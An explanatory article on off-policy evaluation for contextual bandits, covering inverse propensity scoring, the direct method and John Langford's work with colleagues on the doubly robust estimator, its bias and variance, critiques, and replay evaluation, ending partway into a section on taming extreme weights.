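# John Langford on off-policy evaluation and doubly robust estimation

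## When can old logs show how a new policy would perform?

Off-policy evaluation means estimating how well a new way of making decisions would work, using records collected while a different one was in use. For example, a news website that wants to change how it picks the top article on its front page may have months of records of which articles it showed and which visitors clicked. It could also test the new method on live visitors, but it would lose readers if the method were bad. Langford, Strehl and Wortman (2008), in *Exploration Scavenging*, pointed out that the losses from live testing grow in proportion to the number of candidate methods. If the site can estimate their performance from its old records, it can discard most of them without testing them on visitors.

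John Langford, a computer scientist, worked on this problem at Yahoo! and later joined Microsoft, which lists him as the principal developer of Vowpal Wabbit, a machine-learning program. In November 2026, he announced in *The End of AI Frontiers* that he had left Microsoft after a reorganisation of his research group. He did not name a new employer.

### The contextual bandit

Langford and his co-authors treat the website's task as a contextual bandit, a decision problem in which a system observes a context, picks one action and observes the reward for that action only. The context x is the information the site has about a visit, such as the device and the time of day. The action a is the article it shows, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 for no click. Each visit has a reward for every article the site might have shown, but the log records only the reward for the article it did show.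 The theory assumes that visits are independent draws from one fixed distribution.

A policy is a rule, possibly randomised, that picks an action for each context. The logging policy, written μ, was in charge when the site recorded its data; the new policy, π, is the candidate. The probability μ(a|x) with which the logging policy chose article a in context x is called the propensity. The value of the new policy is the average reward it would earn if it were in charge:

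V(π) = E[ Σₐ π(a|x) r(a) ]

where r(a) is the reward of article a on that visit and E is the average over visits.

The site cannot evaluate the new policy just by replaying its log. If the log records a visitor's response to the football article and the new policy would have shown the science article, the log lacks the visitor's response to the science article. Dropping such visits and averaging the rest also gives a wrong answer. Suppose that half of all visitors use phones and half use desktops, and that 2% of phone visitors and 10% of desktop visitors click on football when they see it. The old policy showed football to 90% of phone visitors but only 10% of desktop visitors. A new policy that shows football to everyone has a value of 6%. But 90% of the logged football visits came from phones, so the click rate across all logged football visits is only 2.8%.

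### Predicting the missing rewards, or reweighting the recorded ones

If the site collected many logs of the same size and computed an estimate from each, the estimates would vary. An estimator's bias is the gap between the average of these estimates and the true value, and its variance measures how widely they scatter around that average. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which is the square root of the sum of the squared bias and the variance, gives the typical size of the error.

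The direct method (DM) fills in the missing rewards. An analyst fits a reward model r̂(x, a), a prediction of the reward of each action in each context, and averages its predictions for the actions the new policy would take over the n logged visits:

DM = (1/n) Σᵢ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a)

Every visit contributes to the estimate and none has much weight, so the variance is usually low, but the estimate can be biased. If the analyst's model ignores the visitor's device, it predicts the logged click rate for football, 2.8%, for everyone. The estimate is then 2.8% instead of 6%, and a larger log makes it more precise without correcting the error. A model that includes the device would get this case right, but a real site has thousands of features, and any workable model has to simplify how they affect clicks.

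The simplification also tends to make predictions less accurate for actions that are rare in the log. Strehl, Langford and Kakade (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, gave the example of one action that appears a million times in the log and another that appears a hundred times. A learning algorithm that must trade accuracy on one against accuracy on the other will fit the common action well and the rare one badly. The new policy may still choose the rare action often, especially if the analyst built it to pick the action with the highest predicted reward.

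Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no reward model. It takes the recorded rewards and reweights them:

IPS = (1/n) Σᵢ (π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ(aᵢ|xᵢ)) rᵢ

The fraction is the importance weight. In the football example, each phone visit with football gets a weight of 1/0.9 and each desktop visit with football gets a weight of 1/0.1. These weights restore desktop visitors to their proper share, and the estimate is 6% on average. This works in general because the logging policy picks action a with probability μ(a|x), which cancels the μ(a|x) in the denominator. This leaves Σₐ π(a|x) r(a), the quantity inside the definition of value, so the estimate has no bias if the propensities are correct.

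Importance weighting can have high variance. The variance per visit would be about 0.056 in a live trial of the football policy but is about 0.51 in the weighted log, so the site needs nine times as many logged visits as live ones for the same precision. If the old policy had shown football to 1% of desktop visitors instead of 10%, it would need nearly ninety times as many. The estimate would then depend on a few clicks, each with a weight of 100. The doubly robust estimator, which Langford brought to this problem in 2011 with Miroslav Dudík and Lihong Li, combines a reward model with importance weights.

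The cancellation also fails when a propensity is zero. IPS therefore requires coverage, which means that in every context the logging policy must give nonzero probability to every action the new policy might take.

### Two worlds with the same log

To show how a new policy would perform, a log must include examples of the actions that policy would choose in every context where it would choose them. If a site has only ever shown football, its log can't show how science would do. Langford and colleagues proved that a log can be worthless for this purpose even when the site has shown each of the two articles on half of all visits.

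Their proof uses two equally likely contexts, 0 and 1, and two actions, also 0 and 1. For example, context 0 could be a morning visit and context 1 an evening visit, with football as action 0 and science as action 1. The logging policy always picks the action with the same number as the context, so it picks football in the morning and science in the evening. The new policy does the opposite. Rewards follow one of two patterns.

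| Context | Action | Policy that picks it | Reward in world D | Reward in world D′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | logging | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | new | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | new | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | logging | 1 | 1 |

The logging policy produces only the cases in the top and bottom rows, which are identical in D and D′. In either world, the log contains morning visits with football and no click, and evening visits with science and a click. The new policy would produce only the cases in the two middle rows, and its value is 0 in D and 1 in D′.

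No estimator can distinguish D from D′, because every estimator is calculated from the log and the two worlds produce indistinguishable logs. An estimate of 0.5 is off by 0.5 in both worlds, and any other estimate has a larger error in one of them. The direct method with a model that uses only the article gives exactly 0.5 on average, and nothing in the data contradicts it. Applying the IPS formula anyway gives 0, because no logged action matches the new policy. That value happens to be right in D and is as wrong as possible in D′. More visits under the same logging policy would not help, because the log would still contain no morning visits with science or evening visits with football.

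### Three ways to get usable logs

The most dependable remedy is to randomise deliberately and record the probability of each choice. Suppose the site shows the editor's choice on 90% of visits and otherwise picks at random from ten articles, including the editor's choice. Every article then has a propensity of at least 1% for every visitor, and IPS is unbiased for any policy that chooses among those ten. The drawbacks are that some visitors see articles the editor thinks are worse, and that weights can be as high as 100.

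Langford and colleagues wanted a method that could also use logs from systems without controlled randomness. Their condition is that the choice of action must not depend on the current context. A site that shows football, then science, then football again, regardless of who arrives, satisfies it without any randomness at all. The visitors who saw each article are then a fair sample of all visitors. For a new policy that picks one definite article in each context, the estimate is

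Σₜ rₜ · 1{π(xₜ) = aₜ} / N(aₜ)

where N(a) is the number of times the site showed article a, and 1{…} equals 1 if the new policy would have made the logged choice and 0 otherwise. An article's share of all visits thus does the work of a propensity. The estimate is exactly unbiased if the site fixed the counts N(a) in advance. If the choice of article depended on earlier rounds, the estimate still comes close to the true value, provided that every article appears often enough. With k articles and T visits, the error is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

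Σₐ √( 2 ln(2kT/δ) / N(a) )

For two articles shown 50,000 times each, this guarantees an error below about 0.05 with 95% confidence. That bound is too wide to be very useful when click rates are only a few per cent, although such worst-case bounds usually overstate the actual error. The bound falls to about 0.019 if the site chose between the two articles uniformly at random and the analyst uses the matching weights.

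A third remedy applies to sites that have used several systems over the years. Each system may have chosen articles by context, as long as the decision about which system to run did not depend on context. The analyst redefines the action as "follow system 1", "follow system 2" and so on, and the condition holds again. The analyst can then evaluate any policy that chooses which past system to follow on each visit, and such a policy may perform better than any single system. The analyst still cannot evaluate a policy that shows a visitor an article none of the old systems would have shown that visitor. The condition also fails if a site ran one system on weekdays and another at weekends and weekend readers differ, because the choice of system then depends on context.

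Langford and colleagues wanted to apply their method to advertising at Yahoo!, where the action is a whole slate of ads. A logged visit counts only if the new policy would have shown exactly the same slate. This almost never happens when there are many ads, so the variance becomes enormous. They therefore assumed that an ad's chance of a click is the product of a factor for its position and a factor for the ad on that page, which let them count ads one by one. They also acknowledged the more basic problem that their theorem did not strictly cover their test data, because commercial ad systems choose ads by context.

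### Estimating propensities after the fact

Strehl and colleagues took up that problem two years later. In their setting, the logging policy chooses by context, nobody recorded its probabilities, and its choices on a given day may not be random. They relied on such systems changing over time. If a site shows a certain kind of visitor football on Monday and science on Tuesday, and the two days bring equal numbers of similar visits, the pooled log looks as though the site had chosen between them at random with equal probability. They proved that their estimate has the same expected value as if a single randomised policy, the average of the daily ones, had produced the log.

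The method has a simple form. The analyst estimates the average policy's propensities from the log, writes them μ̂, and computes

(1/n) Σᵢ rᵢ · 1{π(xᵢ) = aᵢ} / max(μ̂(aᵢ|xᵢ), τ)

where τ is a cutoff that replaces any smaller propensity. No weight can then exceed 1/τ. Take the football example with a desktop propensity of 1% and set τ at 0.05. The variance per visit falls from about 5 to about 0.2, but desktop clicks now count for a fifth of what they should, and the estimate averages 2% instead of 6%.

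When the propensities are correct, the cutoff can only bias the estimate downward, because rewards are never negative. Strehl and colleagues regarded this as essential for choosing among many policies, since a learning algorithm that searches for the highest estimate will not favor actions merely because they lack data. But it may overlook an excellent policy if the old systems rarely did what that policy does. Errors in the propensities also weaken the guarantee of a downward bias. If the true propensity is 0.06 and the analyst estimates 0.05, the corresponding rewards count for 20% too much. Such errors can matter more when the cutoff is smaller.

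The proof assumes that visits come from the same distribution throughout and that the daily policies do not depend on the data used for the evaluation. Strehl and colleagues showed how a change in the available actions can cause errors. In their example, one ad runs on the first day until its budget is gone, and another replaces it on the second. Pooling the days gives the second ad a propensity of one half, although the system was certain to show it on the second day. An evaluation on the second day's data therefore doubles the value of the old system, and gives a policy that always picks the first ad a score of zero even if that ad is better. The ads in the log vary only because the available ads changed, which breaks the proof's assumption.

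They tested the method on about a month of records from an online advertising company, using 35 million events for training and a later 19 million for testing. The data covered about 880,000 ads and 3.4 million web pages. They estimated an ad's propensity on a page as the fraction of the page's logged visits in which the ad appeared. They trained a policy to pick the ad most likely to get a click from those that had appeared on the page, and compared it with a random choice among the same ads. A "naive" policy picked the ad with the highest prediction from all ads, including those that had never appeared on the page.

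| Policy | Cutoff τ | Estimated click rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 0.01 | 0.0193 | 0.0187 to 0.0206 |
| Random | 0.01 | 0.0154 | 0.0149 to 0.0166 |
| Learned | 0.05 | 0.0132 | 0.0129 to 0.0137 |
| Random | 0.05 | 0.0111 | 0.0109 to 0.0116 |
| Naive | 0.05 | 0 | 0 to 0.0071 |

The version published at the NIPS machine-learning conference (Strehl, Langford and colleagues, 2010) has the same title but adds Lihong Li as an author and a test on a second real-world dataset.

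The learned policy clearly beats random choice at both cutoffs. The naive policy's score of zero is harder to interpret, because a policy also scores zero if it picks good ads that the old system never tried. Strehl and colleagues checked for this and found that the naive policy's choices were implausible. They did not show that the learned policy would beat the existing system. The existing system's actual click rate on the test data was 0.0213, but this is not directly comparable with the learned policy's estimates, which are biased low by design, and they did not run the learned policy on live traffic to measure its true value.

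The random policy is the same in both rows, but its estimate rises by 39% when the cutoff drops from 0.05 to 0.01, and the two intervals are far apart. The intervals account for chance in the sample but not for the bias that the cutoff introduces. The rise is larger than the gap between the learned and random policies at either cutoff.

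## How does the doubly robust estimator work?

The doubly robust (DR) estimator starts from the direct method's prediction and uses the logged rewards to correct it. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, applied it to policies that pick one definite action in each context. The journal version, by Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2014), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, also covers randomised policies:

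DR = (1/n) Σᵢ [ Σₐ π(a|xᵢ) r̂(xᵢ, a) + (π(aᵢ|xᵢ) / μ̂(aᵢ|xᵢ)) (rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)) ]

Here μ̂ is the propensity the analyst uses, which may be recorded by the site or estimated. The first part is the reward model's prediction for the new policy. The second part subtracts the model's prediction for the logged visit and action from the logged reward, then multiplies the difference by the importance weight. If the model underestimates the rewards of the actions the new policy prefers, these differences are positive on average and raise the estimate.

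The doubly robust estimator reduces to IPS when the reward model predicts zero everywhere, and to DM without the correction.

### A worked example

Suppose a help website shows each visitor one of two answers, A or B, and the reward is 1 if the answer solves the visitor's problem and 0 otherwise. The site has no information about its visitors, so there is only one context. The log has 1,000 records, collected under a logging policy that showed B with probability 0.1. B solves the problem 60% of the time, but the reward model predicts 50%. The new policy always shows B, so its true value is 0.60.

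A typical log contains 100 records of B, 60 of them successes. The three estimates are then:

- DM gives 0.50, the model's prediction.
- IPS gives each success a weight of 10, and 60 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.60.
- DR starts at 0.50. The 60 successes each exceed the prediction by 0.5 and the 40 failures each fall short by 0.5, a net difference of 10. Multiplying by the weight of 10 and dividing by 1,000 adds 0.10, which gives 0.60.

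IPS and DR differ when the log is less typical. If the site happened to show B 110 times, with 66 successes, IPS would give 0.66, although B's success rate in the log would still be 60%. DR would give 0.61, because the extra records change only the correction. Over many logs of this size, both estimates average 0.60, but the standard error is about 0.075 for IPS and 0.050 for DR, so IPS would need about 2.3 times as many records to be as precise. DM does not vary in this example and is always wrong by 0.10.

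### The bias is a product of two errors

The estimator is called "doubly robust" because it has no bias if either the reward model or the propensities are correct. Dudík and colleagues also work out what happens when neither is correct. For one context and the action that the new policy picks in it, let r* be the action's true average reward and Δ the reward model's error, so that the model predicts r* + Δ. Let μ be the true propensity and μ̂ the assumed one.

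1. The first part of the formula contributes r* + Δ.
2. With probability μ, the logging policy picked the same action. The logged reward is then lower than the prediction by Δ on average, and the correction averages −Δ/μ̂. If the logging policy picked another action, the correction is zero. Over all visits in this context, it therefore averages −Δμ/μ̂.
3. The sum is r* + Δ(1 − μ/μ̂), or r* + Δδ, where δ = 1 − μ/μ̂ is the relative error in the propensity.

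Averaging over contexts gives the bias of DR, and the same steps give the other two:

| Estimator | Bias |
|---|---|
| DM | E[Δ] |
| IPS | −E[r*δ] |
| DR | E[Δδ] |

In the example, Δ is −0.1. If the analyst wrongly assumes a propensity of 0.125 for B, δ is 0.2, and IPS averages 0.48 while DR averages 0.58. The table also shows two larger errors in the other direction.

| Assumed propensity of B (true value 0.1) | δ | Average IPS estimate | Average DR estimate |
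|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.05 | −1 | 1.20 | 0.70 |
| 0.01 | −9 | 6.00 | 1.50 |

DM averages 0.50 in every row. DR is closer to the truth than IPS in every row where the assumed propensity is wrong, but in the last row it is much worse than DM and gives a success rate of 150%. In any one context, overstating a propensity can't push δ above 1, so it can't make DR more biased than DM. Understating it can push δ down without limit, and once the assumed propensity is less than half the true one, δ is below −1 and DR is more biased than DM.

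Moderately overstating the propensity can reduce the error. With an assumed propensity of 0.125, the RMSE of DR is about 0.045, slightly lower than with the correct value, because the smaller weights reduce the variance by more than they increase the squared bias. Dudík and colleagues mention slightly inflating propensities as a possible way to reduce variance.

The bias is an average of products, so DR is unbiased if at least one of the two models is right in each context. For example, the reward model might be accurate for phone visitors and the propensities for desktop visitors. Where coverage fails, μ is zero and δ is 1, so the bias is Δ, the same as for DM. DR can't replace the missing data, so it depends entirely on the reward model there.

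The derivation treats the reward model and the propensities as fixed before the analyst looks at the evaluation records. The analyst can ensure this by splitting the log, fitting the models on one part and computing the estimate on the other. Without a split, a very flexible reward model could fit the logged rewards exactly. All the differences in the correction would then be zero, and DR would reduce to DM with an overfitted model. Propensities that the site recorded at the time meet the condition automatically. If the analyst estimates them instead, the estimate for each record may use separate data and earlier records, but not that record or later ones.

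### Where the variance comes from

For a logging policy that stays the same over time and a new policy that picks one action per context, the variance of DR has three terms:

Var(DR) = (1/n) { E[ σ² μ/μ̂² ] + Var[ r* + Δδ ] + E[ Δ² μ(1 − μ)/μ̂² ] }

The first term comes from randomness in the rewards, where σ² is the variance of the reward for the new policy's action in a given context. The second comes from differences between contexts. The third arises because the log contains the new policy's action on only some visits. For IPS, r* replaces Δ in the third term, so a reward model can reduce variance. The variance of DM has only a term for differences between contexts, so it is usually low.

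In the help-site example with correct propensities, the first term is 0.24/0.1 = 2.40 per record for both IPS and DR, and the second is zero. The third is 3.24 for IPS and 0.09 for DR. The totals of 5.64 and 2.49 give the standard errors of 0.075 and 0.050. A perfect reward model would only reduce the DR total to 2.40, so the model's rough guess of 50% achieves nearly all the possible reduction in variance. A live trial of the new policy would have a variance of 0.24 per visit, about a tenth of DR's.

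The gain is much smaller when rewards are rare, because randomness in the rewards then accounts for most of the variance. In the earlier football example, with click rates of 2% and 10%, IPS had a variance of about 0.51 per visit, and a perfect reward model would lower it only to about 0.46. A bad model can raise the variance, since Δ² exceeds r*² whenever the model predicts more than twice the true rate. Dudík and colleagues concluded that DR "virtually always improves" on IPS, but by their formulas that depends on a reasonable reward model.

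### From survey sampling to bandits

The formula is older than its use in contextual bandits. Claes Cassel, Carl-Erik Särndal and Jan Wretman proposed it in 1976 for estimating a population average from a sample survey. They used a regression to predict everyone's answer, averaged the predictions, and added the weighted average of the prediction errors in the sample. Rosén (2000), in *Generalized Regression Estimation and Pareto πps*, called their estimator the embryo of the generalised regression estimator used in surveys. Survey designers choose the sampling probabilities themselves, so the correction mainly protected them against a wrong regression.

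In 1994 James Robins, Andrea Rotnitzky and Lue Ping Zhao independently proposed a more general version for data with missing values, where the analyst usually has to estimate the probabilities. Bang and Robins (2005) credit a 1999 paper by Daniel Scharfstein, Rotnitzky and Robins with showing that this estimator was doubly robust. In *Marginal Mean Models for Dynamic Regimes*, Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001) then estimated the average outcome of following a rule for choosing patients' treatments, using records in which staff had not always followed it. Such a rule is a policy, although in medicine one treatment can also affect the patient's later condition, which the contextual bandit setting assumes does not happen.

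In 2011, Dudík and colleagues thanked Deepak Agarwal for introducing them to the technique and credited the form of their estimator to Cassel and his co-authors. They said the technique had not previously been studied for policy learning. In the later journal version, they acknowledged that the estimator of Murphy and her co-authors reduces to the same formula in the bandit setting.

The 2011 paper brought the method to policy evaluation in contextual bandits and analysed how it behaves when both models are wrong. Most earlier analyses described what happens as the sample grows without limit, or assumed that at least one model had the correct form. The bias and variance formulas above hold for a log of any size and don't require either model to have the correct form. The bias formula also covers logging policies that changed as they learned. Dudík and colleagues believed this style of analysis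 was new. The journal version notes that Stijn Vansteelandt, Maarten Bekaert and Gerda Claeskens published the bias formula for fixed logging policies in 2012.

### When both models are wrong

The double robustness guarantee applies when one of the two models is right, but in practice both are usually somewhat wrong. A statistician who had modelled both outcomes and treatments in earlier work commented on *Survey Statistics* (2026), a blog post about double robustness, that this was why he hadn't been sure what to do with the property. Bang and Robins had recommended the method for routine use, arguing that it gives the analyst two chances to be nearly right. Kang and Schafer tested that advice in *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2007) with a simulation in which both models were wrong but looked good.

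They estimated the average of a quantity that was missing for half the population. This has the same form as off-policy evaluation if "responding" is the action and the new policy makes everyone respond. The true average was 210, but the average among respondents was 200. Four hidden variables determined both the outcome and the chance of responding, and the analyst saw only distorted versions of them. An ordinary regression on the distorted variables still explained 81% of the variation in the outcome in a sample of 200. For both the outcome and the chance of responding, the predictors from the wrong model had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from the correct model.

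Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size. These are the results with both models wrong:

| Method | RMSE, samples of 200 | RMSE, samples of 1,000 | Median error, samples of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (equivalent to DM) | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Weighting (IPS divided by the average weight) | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| DR | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

DR was the worst of the three, and its RMSE grew with more data. The best of the other estimators tested that combine the two models had an RMSE of 2.10 in the larger samples, still worse than regression. When either model was correct, however, the plain DR estimator had almost no bias and an RMSE below 1.8.

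The bias formula explains how models that look nearly right can produce such errors. Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, reran the simulation and found a sample of 1,000 in which DR gave −2,213. One person in it should have had a weight of 38.7 but received a weight of 17,068. The propensity model put that person's chance of responding near zero when it was about 0.026, an absolute error of less than 0.03. But δ for such a person is about −440, so the correction multiplies any error in the regression by 440. A propensity model is therefore "nearly correct" only if its relative error is small, which is hard to achieve when propensities are tiny. A few freak samples don't account for the whole result, because the standard deviation of DR was still about 30, against 1.5 for regression, after Robins and colleagues removed the two worst.

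They also argued that the simulation happened to favor regression. When they reversed which outcomes were missing, with both models wrong and samples of 1,000, the RMSE was about 5.2 for regression and 3.4 for DR. Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, agreed that cases where regression fails are just as easy to build. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, found one by changing a single distorted variable. In the larger samples, regression had an RMSE of 2.67 and some doubly robust estimators had about 1.5, but the plain DR formula, which Dudík and colleagues later used, had an RMSE of 441. Tan's result therefore supports double robustness in general, but gives little support to the plain formula when propensities are badly estimated.

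Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Rejoinder*, denied that they had picked a favorable case and said they had expected DR to win. They agreed that regression had been lucky in that its overpredictions and underpredictions for the missing people nearly cancelled. In the reversed simulation, they plotted the regression's errors against the estimated propensities and saw a clear pattern. Adding terms for that pattern reduced the regression's RMSE to about 2.8, lower than that of any doubly robust estimator Robins and colleagues had tried. They did not recommend regression for routine use, and said that either approach can work well if the analyst checks it carefully.

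Better propensity estimates greatly reduced DR's error. Ridgeway and McCaffrey (2007), in *Comment*, replaced the standard logistic regression with boosting, which combines many simple models and tends to avoid extreme probabilities. In samples of 1,000 with the distorted variables, this cut DR's RMSE from 51.3 times that of outcome regression to 0.9 times. Tsiatis and Davidian suggested using outcome regression alone for people with very small estimated propensities and DR for everyone else.

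Kang and Schafer's objection is therefore strong for logs like those of Strehl and colleagues, where the analyst has to estimate the propensities afterwards. It is much weaker when a site randomises deliberately and records the probabilities correctly. In that case δ is zero, so a wrong reward model causes no bias, although large weights still cause variance.

When propensities are estimated, a cutoff like the one Strehl and colleagues used can limit the error, and Dudík and colleagues assume such a limit on the weights in their journal version. For the person with the weight of 17,068, a minimum propensity of 0.01 would have changed δ from −440 to about −1.6, which still gives a larger error than the regression alone. A minimum of 0.05 would have made δ about 0.5, and the correction would have removed half of the regression's error for people like this one.

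## How accurate is it, and what do later estimators repair?

Dudík and colleagues first tested the doubly robust estimator in 2011 on problems where they knew the right answer. They used nine public classification datasets, in which each example has features and one correct label. They treated the features as the context and the choice of label as the action, with a loss of 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the right one, so a policy's average loss was its error rate.

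For each dataset, they trained a classifier on one half and used it as the new policy. In the other half, they picked one label at random for each example and hid the losses of all the others, which gave them a log with exactly known propensities. They repeated the hiding 500 times and compared the estimates with the true error rate. Dudík and colleagues reported these RMSEs:

| Dataset | Labels | Examples | IPS | DR | DM |
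|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecoli | 8 | 336 | 0.137 | 0.101 | 0.129 |
| glass | 6 | 214 | 0.194 | 0.142 | 0.147 |
| letter | 26 | 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.030 | 0.213 |
| optdigits | 10 | 5,620 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.175 |
| page-blocks | 5 | 5,473 | 0.012 | 0.011 | 0.063 |
| pendigits | 10 | 10,992 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.208 |
| satimage | 6 | 6,435 | 0.021 | 0.019 | 0.174 |
| vehicle | 4 | 846 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.281 |
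| yeast | 10 | 1,484 | 0.099 | 0.076 | 0.193 |

DR beats DM on every dataset and IPS on seven of the nine. It ties with IPS on optdigits and is slightly worse on pendigits, so the abstract's claim that DR "uniformly improves over existing techniques" is too strong. The loss on pendigits and the gain on page-blocks are both small enough to come from rounding and chance. DM beats IPS on the two smallest datasets, where the variance of IPS is largest.

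The three near-ties probably arise because the policies were accurate on those datasets. When a policy rarely makes a mistake, nearly all its losses are zero and IPS has little variance for DR to remove. If the test had counted correct labels instead of mistakes, the RMSE of IPS would have been three times as large for a policy with a 10% error rate. DR's would have stayed the same, because the reward model's predictions flip along with the outcomes. However, the test favored DR by fitting its reward model to training data that included the loss of every label, which a real log never does.

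### Training a policy on the estimates

The gains were larger when Dudík and colleagues used the estimates to train a new classifier from partly hidden data. With an algorithm based on gradient descent, the error rate on optdigits fell from 0.644 with IPS to 0.090 with DR. With one based on decision trees, it fell from 0.840 to 0.178. DR had a lower error rate than IPS on all nine datasets with both algorithms.

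Part of this gap arises because IPS assigns a loss of zero to every label that was not tried in the log. If the logged label was correct, its loss is also zero, so all ten labels have the same loss and the algorithm learns nothing from the example. DR instead fills in the missing losses using the reward model's predictions. The Offset Tree, which Alina Beygelzimer and Langford had designed in 2009 for learning from such data, was a stronger competitor than IPS. The tree-based version of DR had a lower error than the Offset Tree on six datasets and a slightly higher one on three.

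Dudík and colleagues also tried to recover the average number of visits per user to an internet portal, using 3.9 million records from March 2010. They hid some users' visit counts, with a probability that depended on the users' features, and estimated the overall average from the rest. DR's RMSE was on average 13.6% lower than IPS's. IPS would need about a third more data to match DR.

In all these tests, the estimators had the exact propensities. The results therefore show how much a reward model reduces variance, but they don't test the case Kang and Schafer had warned about, in which both models are wrong.

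### A real search log

In *Sample-efficient Nonstationary Policy Evaluation for Contextual Bandits*, Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2012) used 1.2 million records of web searches from July 2011. The action was to put a web link, a news item or a film snippet at the top of the results. The reward was 1 for a click on the top result, −1 for a click on a lower one, and 0 otherwise. They fitted the reward model on the first million records and split the rest into ten subsets.

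As a check, they estimated the value of the logging policy itself, which they knew and scaled to 1. These are the figures that Dudík and colleagues gave in the 2014 journal version:

| Estimator | Average estimate | Standard deviation across subsets |
|---|---|---|
| IPS | 0.995 | 0.041 |
| DR | 0.974 | 0.039 |
| DM | 1.213 | 0.010 |

DM overestimated by 21%, although its estimates varied least. DR varied slightly less than IPS but was further from the truth, and its RMSE on a single subset works out to about 0.047, compared with 0.041 for IPS. Dudík and colleagues attributed DR's slight bias to imperfect logging, which made the recorded propensities only approximately right. That is plausible, but IPS used the same propensities and shows no clear bias. DR's underestimate is only about twice its standard error, so chance could also explain it.

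Langford and his coauthors were surprised that IPS did so well. In 2012 they suggested that the reward model's predictions were close to zero, which would make DR nearly the same as IPS. In 2014 they suggested that the reward model was not accurate enough. They nevertheless kept the claim in the journal abstract that DR "uniformly" improves over existing techniques.

### Policies that keep learning

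The tests so far evaluate fixed policies. An adaptive policy changes as it learns from its own past rounds, so what it shows the 300th visitor depends on what it showed the previous 299 and how they responded. Reweighting would have to use the probability of the whole sequence of choices. If the logging policy chose among ten articles uniformly at random, a matching sequence of 300 choices would have a weight of 10³⁰⁰, and in practice no log would contain one.

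Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms*, avoided this with a method called replay. Langford was a co-author, as he was of *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010), which contains an earlier sketch of the method. Replay needs a log in which the site chose among K articles uniformly at random, and it works as follows:

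1. Start the policy with an empty history and read the log from the beginning.
2. For each visit, work out which article the policy would show, given the visitor and everything it has learned so far.
3. If the log has the same article, count the reward and let the policy learn from the visit. Otherwise, discard the visit and leave the policy unchanged.

The logged article matches the policy's pick with probability 1/K, whichever article the policy picks, so the visits the replay keeps are a random sample of all visits. Li and colleagues proved that any history of T rounds is exactly as likely in the replay as in a live run. But replaying T rounds takes KT logged visits on average.

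A single replay can still be badly wrong. Li and colleagues gave the example of a policy that uses its first visitor to select one article to show forever, with equal chances of selecting an article everyone clicks or an article no one clicks. Its value is 0.5, but every replay gives either 0 or 1, however long the log, so the analyst has to average several replays. Estimates for the learning algorithms they tried on real data were much more stable, varying by only 1% to 2.4% across random subsamples of a day's log.

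Li and colleagues also compared replay with live traffic on Yahoo!'s front page, which is a stronger test than hiding labels in a complete dataset. They collected about 40 million randomised events over ten days in November 2009, with about 20 articles available at any moment. Over the same days, another group of visitors saw the article that Yahoo!'s own system rated highest. That system's replayed and live click rates were very close every day. To get this agreement, they had to count a user's repeated views of an article as a single visit, because people become less likely to click on an article they keep seeing.

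When Li and colleagues tested replay on algorithms that learn, editors' unlogged rules sometimes forced an article onto the live page, so they divided each algorithm's replayed click rate by its live rate and checked whether the ratio was the same for different algorithms on the same day. The slope relating the ratios of a simple algorithm and one that grouped users by age and gender was 1.019, close to the ideal of 1. For the simple algorithm and a fully personalised one, it was 1.113. Their conclusion that replay compares algorithms reliably is safe for large differences, but if the slope of 1.113 reflects an 11% discrepancy between algorithms, it could reverse a comparison between two that differ by 5%.

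### Replay with a doubly robust estimate

Few sites can reasonably choose actions uniformly at random. When the logged actions were not chosen uniformly, an analyst can use rejection sampling, which keeps each record with a probability equal to its importance weight times a constant c. This corrects for the logging policy's uneven choice of actions, provided that c is small enough to keep every probability at or below 1. One very small propensity requires a very small c, so the analyst has to discard almost all the records. In a test with 20,000 records, rejection sampling kept 264.

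In 2012, Dudík and colleagues computed a doubly robust estimate from every record, including those the policy did not get to learn from, so rejection affects only how the policy's history grows and no longer which rewards count. They also let c rise above the safe level, with a setting q that controls roughly how often the acceptance probability would exceed 1. A higher q keeps more records but distorts the policy's history. The distortion builds up because a policy with a wrong history makes different choices later. In the worst case, the bias in the total reward grows with the square of the number of rounds.

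They tested this on 40,000 news articles, with a classifier that learned over 300 rounds to assign each article to one of four categories. The estimates are of its average error rate:

| Method | RMSE | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DM | 0.0329 | 0.0328 | 0.0027 |
| Rejection sampling | 0.0179 | 0.0007 | 0.0181 |
| DR, q = 0 | 0.0129 | 0.0046 | 0.0122 |
| DR, q = 0.01 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0062 |
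| DR, q = 0.05 | 0.0123 | 0.0107 | 0.0061 |
| DR, q = 0.1 | 0.0946 | 0.0946 | 0.0053 |

At its best setting, the new method halved the error of rejection sampling. With q at 0.1, its error was more than five times that of rejection sampling and nearly three times that of DM. The standard deviation doesn't reveal this problem, because it is lowest among the DR settings where the bias is largest. Dudík and colleagues could identify the best q because they knew the true error rate, but they left open how to choose q in practice. When they evaluated a fixed policy instead, every q from 0.01 to 0.1 gave an RMSE between 0.0055 and 0.0058, so the earlier large error at 0.1 seems to come from the policy's distorted history.

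The method's clearest advantage is that it can handle longer histories than rejection sampling, which extracted only one history of 300 rounds from the log and couldn't complete one of 500.

### Taming extreme weights

Large importance weights can give DR high variance even when the reward model is perfect, so the next two repairs change the weights. Miroslav Dudík worked on both, but Langford was not an author of either. If the reward model stays the same, both repairs keep the DR formula and only replace the importance weight w with another weight, ŵ. The table shows how weights of 1, 10 and 100 change under example settings.

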